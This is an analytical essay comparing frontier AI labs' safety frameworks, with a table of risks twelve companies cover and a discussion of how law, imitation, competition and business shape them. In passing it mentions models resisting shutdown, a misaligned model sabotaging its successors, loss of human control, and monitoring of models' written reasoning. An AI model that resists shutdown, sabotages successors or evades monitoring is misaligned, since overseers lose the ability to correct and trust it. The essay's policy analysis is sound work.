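Several reviewers were sceptical of the labs' favourite methods. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention", and another called monitoring written reasoning untrustworthy. The first reviewer is right that finding a dangerous aim inside a model doesn't remove it, but detection can prevent harm if somebody acts on it in time, as OpenAI's new monitoring rules require. The second criticism is too sweeping, because Google's experiment with hidden shortcuts suggests that written reasoning is informative as long as nobody trains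 on it.

The grades depend on who awards them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, but it would have been less likely to change the order much, because the companies at the bottom had published little for anyone to assess. The order also rewards openness. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe them.

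Mistral objected to being ranked last. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers decide how to adapt the models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies privately deciding what is safe.

Mistral has a point about scrutiny, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that open weights give outside researchers deep access. But customers can remove safeguards as well as add them, and Mistral can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Both are reasons to test more thoroughly before release. A company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, but the institute found neither at Mistral.

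## Other explanations for what the labs prepare for

The companies in the AI Safety Index differ widely in how much safety work they do, but much less in which risks their safety frameworks cover. This fits poorly with the idea that leaders' theories of how general AI will arrive shape safety work, because leaders with different theories should also disagree about what could go wrong. Law, imitation, competition and experience with the models could all make the frameworks similar, even if those theories had no influence.

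### Twelve frameworks side by side

The table shows which risks each company covers. The first six rows are based on the companies' latest documents, and the other six on METR's December 2025 survey. "Compliance only" means the company covers the risk in a separate document for regulators but sets no threshold for it in its voluntary policy. A "yes" can mean anything from a detailed threshold to a single sentence.

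| Company | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Compliance only | Yes | Yes | Compliance only |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compliance only | Compliance only |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | As part of loss of control | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | As part of autonomy | Yes | Yes |
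| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Self-replication | No |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Eleven of the twelve documents cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover some kind of cyberattack. None sets a threshold for robots or continual learning, so the table has no columns for them.

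Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the same five risks as Google's, so Hassabis's theory isn't needed to explain Google's list. Musk and Hassabis have very different ideas about what makes AI safe, but their companies' lists of risks differ only on automated research.

The companies' customers seem to explain the most unusual entries. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA also covers large-scale discrimination. A business that buys a model is likely to run into these problems long before it has to consider biological weapons.

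### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company uses thresholds to identify catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. In such an incident, a model might give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

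California's AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That is less than two years' pay at the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, so the fine alone probably won't change a large lab's plans. Being caught breaking a published promise might hurt the lab more than the fine.

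The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, so a lab can add any that its own roadmap makes urgent.

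A lab's coverage of manipulation is a good indicator of the EU code's influence, because the code lists that risk and California's law doesn't. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's law, and covered malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI listed all four of the code's risks and credited the code in a footnote. Microsoft's February 2026 framework includes loss of control and manipulation, which were missing from the version in METR's survey. Anthropic left manipulation out of its summary of the risks when it announced its compliance framework for SB 53, but its current description includes it.

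The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". xAI uses the same words, and OpenAI and Microsoft use very similar ones. This shared wording is much more likely to come from their lawyers reading the same document than from several leaders changing their theories of AI within a year.

However, listing a risk is easier than preparing for it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed manipulation again in its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The code calls for measurable tiers for each risk. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after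 release. xAI hasn't written a section on manipulation.

Google went further and set a threshold in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the company had developed new tests involving human participants. Google attributes the threshold to its own research on manipulation, but it also came two months after the code. The research may have made a threshold possible, but Google may have set one then because of the code.

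Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and its framework still leaves manipulation out. That fits the legal explanation, but Meta also says that its framework covers only catastrophes that are plausible, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and that it deals with more gradual harms elsewhere. Persuading a population usually takes time, so it would usually count as a gradual harm. A company can therefore exclude a risk because of how it defines catastrophe, without first assessing how likely the risk is.

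The law's effect is easiest to see at Anthropic and OpenAI, which have separate compliance documents, because their voluntary policies show what they chose to cover without it. The law added cyberattacks and manipulation for Anthropic, and manipulation and tiers for loss of control for OpenAI. Google has a single document, which the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes. A single document is probably simpler for the company, but it makes Google's own priorities harder to separate from its legal duties.

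The legal explanation works least well for automated AI research. Seven of the twelve companies cover it, although neither California's definition nor the code's four headings include it as a separate risk. The code does mention self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control.

The laws also came after the first frameworks and borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. So when xAI follows the code, it may be adopting worries that began with people at other labs who expected scaling to produce dangerous AI.

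### Who copied whom

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023. When it first compared them in August 2024, it had only Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's, published in that order. By December 2025 there were twelve.

Some companies acknowledge their sources. OpenAI credits METR's proposal in its compliance document, Google cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote, and Microsoft traces its framework to the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. Other borrowing is evident from similar wording. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic, a company that makes coding models, used almost the same phrase. Meta's criteria for a catastrophe closely resemble OpenAI's. These similarities make it unlikely that the companies came up with the ideas independently, though they don't show who borrowed from whom.

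Companies also share tests, which may matter more than shared wording. Both Meta and xAI have used MASK to measure honesty. A company that wants to check for help with biological weapons can start with existing question sets and hire one of several outside testers. To check how a model's values change over a year of office work, it would have to invent the test. So even a company that believes in continual learning has a practical reason to start with the usual risks.

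Copying doesn't necessarily show a lack of thought. Twelve companies that consulted the same experts would produce similar lists, and the experts might be right. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. If other companies did the same, a good safeguard at one lab would tend to spread.

Weakened commitments can also spread between labs. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In April, Meta replaced its instruction to stop developing a model rated Critical with an instruction to develop it with safeguards. The timing is consistent with that fear, but Meta also made the Critical threshold easier to reach, and nothing in its framework connects the change to Anthropic.

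Imitation can't explain why the first company chose the risks it did, or why any company departs from what the others do. Anthropic, for example, removed cyberattacks from its voluntary policy when almost every other company's policy covered them.

### Why Anthropic says it can't hold back alone

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. Version 3.0 dropped this. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody gains much by holding back alone.

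Suppose two labs each have a model that could help someone make a weapon, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both release it. If one lab holds back, most of the people who want the weapon can use the other lab's model, so the chance falls only to 9%. If both hold back, it falls to 1%. A lab that acts alone gives up its customers to reduce the risk by one percentage point, while an agreement between the labs would reduce it by nine. Anthropic adds that a careful lab that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and that less responsible companies might take the lead. In that case, holding back alone could increase the risk.

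The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

This is why the policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models is now one of the recommendations instead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has argued that the highest level of security isn't currently possible.

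Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last. A footnote already contained the escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

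Their criticisms are still substantial. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and a report admitting this would attract less attention than a pause. Anthropic could have made promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models. And if collective action really is the problem, by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In March 2026, they thought it wasn't doing enough. Amodei's calls for legislation later that year partly answer them.

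The collective-action argument is strong for weapons, because a determined user can switch to another company's model. It is weaker for a misaligned model that might sabotage its successors, because Anthropic can remove that danger by not using the model, whatever OpenAI does.

Google reasons similarly about its competitors. Its framework describes AI safety as a global public good and warns that some safeguards do little unless the whole industry adopts them. When assessing a release, Google may also consider whether a similar public model has weaker safeguards, because its own model would then add less risk. This is sensible for one company, but if every company did it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

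Competition mostly affects how strict a framework is and has little effect on which risks it covers. Competitive pressure also depends partly on a leader's roadmap. A leader who expects each model to speed up work on the next has a lot to lose from falling a few months behind. LeCun, who considers language models a dead end, would have little reason to worry if a competitor built a better one.

### What the labs have seen their models do

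Labs also respond to events. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, also reached a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but now said companies might have to control its pace to give society time to adapt. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, although its roadmap hadn't changed.

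xAI's approach to hacking also changed as models improved. In August 2025 it relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June 2026 it considered frontier models good enough to give attackers meaningful help, and it listed moderation filters and monitoring as further safeguards. The EU code may have contributed to this, but xAI had a good reason to act without it.

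Anthropic is a partial exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company proposed legislation that treats the large-scale discovery of software flaws as one of four catastrophic risks, and that it cited as evidence the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found in every major operating system and browser. But Anthropic's own voluntary policy still has no threshold for hacking. In 2025 the company wrote that it might never need one, because the same abilities help defenders.

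Observed ability explains well when a lab acts, but it can't fully explain what the lab was watching for. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for hacking in 2025, more than a year before Astra reached it, so somebody had to imagine a model with that ability first. Theories of AI are most useful at this stage, when there is nothing to observe yet.

Labs also observe only the systems they build. A company that trains language models to program will discover that they can hack, and a company that builds robots will discover that they can damage property. A lab's roadmap therefore influences which problems it encounters first, even if it responds to them without thinking about theory.

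### Whether the theory came from the business

The explanations so far don't cover why each leader holds a particular roadmap. A leader may have chosen it to suit the company's products, computing power or investors, in which case the business would explain both the theory and the safety work.

Sutskever's career is the best evidence that leaders may favor theories that suit their companies. He seems to have put little value on new ideas while at OpenAI, which had enormous computing power, but stresses the need for them at SSI, which has much less. Hassabis's view that general AI needs both scaling and new ideas also suits Google, which has enough researchers to pursue both. Adcock described Figure as short of computing power in the same month that it agreed to a large computing deal.

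None of this proves that they changed their beliefs to suit their companies. Sutskever's worry about running out of training data would be a reason to look for new ideas wherever he worked. Researchers also choose their employers, and one who believes in scaling will probably want to work at a company with many chips. Their theories can therefore match their companies' business without anyone changing their beliefs.

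The strongest evidence on the other side is that LeCun and Silver both held their theories before founding companies based on them. OpenAI also seems to have believed in scaling before it had products, since Pachocki dates that belief to about 2017. His account is weaker evidence because he gave it nine years later, after the strategy had worked.

Burdensome safety measures also help to distinguish sincere belief from marketing. OpenAI's extra monitoring and its rule against training on models' written reasoning would do little to impress investors, so its leaders probably believe what they say about where the danger comes from.

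The business explanation is more convincing for what the labs don't prepare for. None of the large labs sells a general model that updates its own weights as it works, and none has a rule for retesting such a model. In this case the safety work follows the current product, whatever the labs' leaders believe about the future.

### Agreement on slowing down

In 2026, leaders with different theories began to support the same response. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had over 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

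According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever, Legg and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. In September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Between them, these people have argued for scaling, new ideas that are still missing, systems that learn quickly, and robots as paths to general AI.

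They agreed on less than this suggests. The letter asked for the tools to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them yet. OpenAI's official endorsement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, said that the world would need to control the pace "at some point in the future". Leaders could sign whether they expected research to speed up next year or in ten years.

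Competition explains the form of the request well. If no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, the labs can still ask a government to make everyone slow down. An international effort would also address Amodei's worry about rivals in China. The Hugging Face attack probably explains some of the timing, since the letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It can't explain everyone's position, because Hassabis had already said in January that a slower pace might be good.

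The roadmaps had also moved closer together. The letter is specifically about AI that automates AI research, the risk that Amodei's and Pachocki's theories make most urgent. But a person can worry about automated research without thinking it is the only path to general AI. Legg helped write a Google safety plan that assumes automated research could cause runaway progress. Sutskever would rather build something other than self-improving AI, but he can still want limits on the labs that are building it.

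Critics suspect a simpler motive, self-interest. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that mainly benefit the companies they regulate. The charge is plausible for some of the rules Anthropic has proposed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's legislation would require developers of frontier models to test them and publish summaries of the results. A company with thousands of staff can absorb those costs more easily than a newcomer, though applying the rules only to the largest developers would reduce that advantage.

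The charge is less convincing for a speed limit. If a leading lab has to wait 90 days before it uses a new model to help build the next, a competitor three months behind can catch up, unless it has to wait too. A limit that applied equally to everyone would suit the leader by keeping the labs in the same order, but it would also delay the leader's own products. A proposal can also be a good idea even if it benefits the company that makes it. It matters more whether the limit would make the research safer, which depends on what the labs do with the extra time.

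### What the rival explanations leave over

Law and imitation account for most of what the frameworks have in common. Competition helps explain how strict they are, and experience with the models helps explain when labs tighten them. The roadmaps better explain work that began before any of these factors could have caused it. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team before any law required it or any competitor had a framework to copy, and Anthropic added its AI research threshold before SB 53 existed. Neither company's models could do much research at the time.

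The roadmaps also explain the methods better than the lists do. No law requires OpenAI to read its models' reasoning or LeCun to put guardrails in a planner's cost function. Each safeguard comes from a view of how the system thinks, and neither would make much sense in the other system.

Continual learning is the hardest test of these explanations because they make opposite predictions about it. The law doesn't name it, no competitor has a threshold to copy, and no incident has yet forced a lab to deal with it. A lab that responded only to laws, competitors and past incidents would ignore it, but a lab that followed the roadmap of Hassabis, Pachocki, Sutskever or Silver would prepare for it. These four leaders' labs have published no rule for when a model that keeps learning needs new safety tests.
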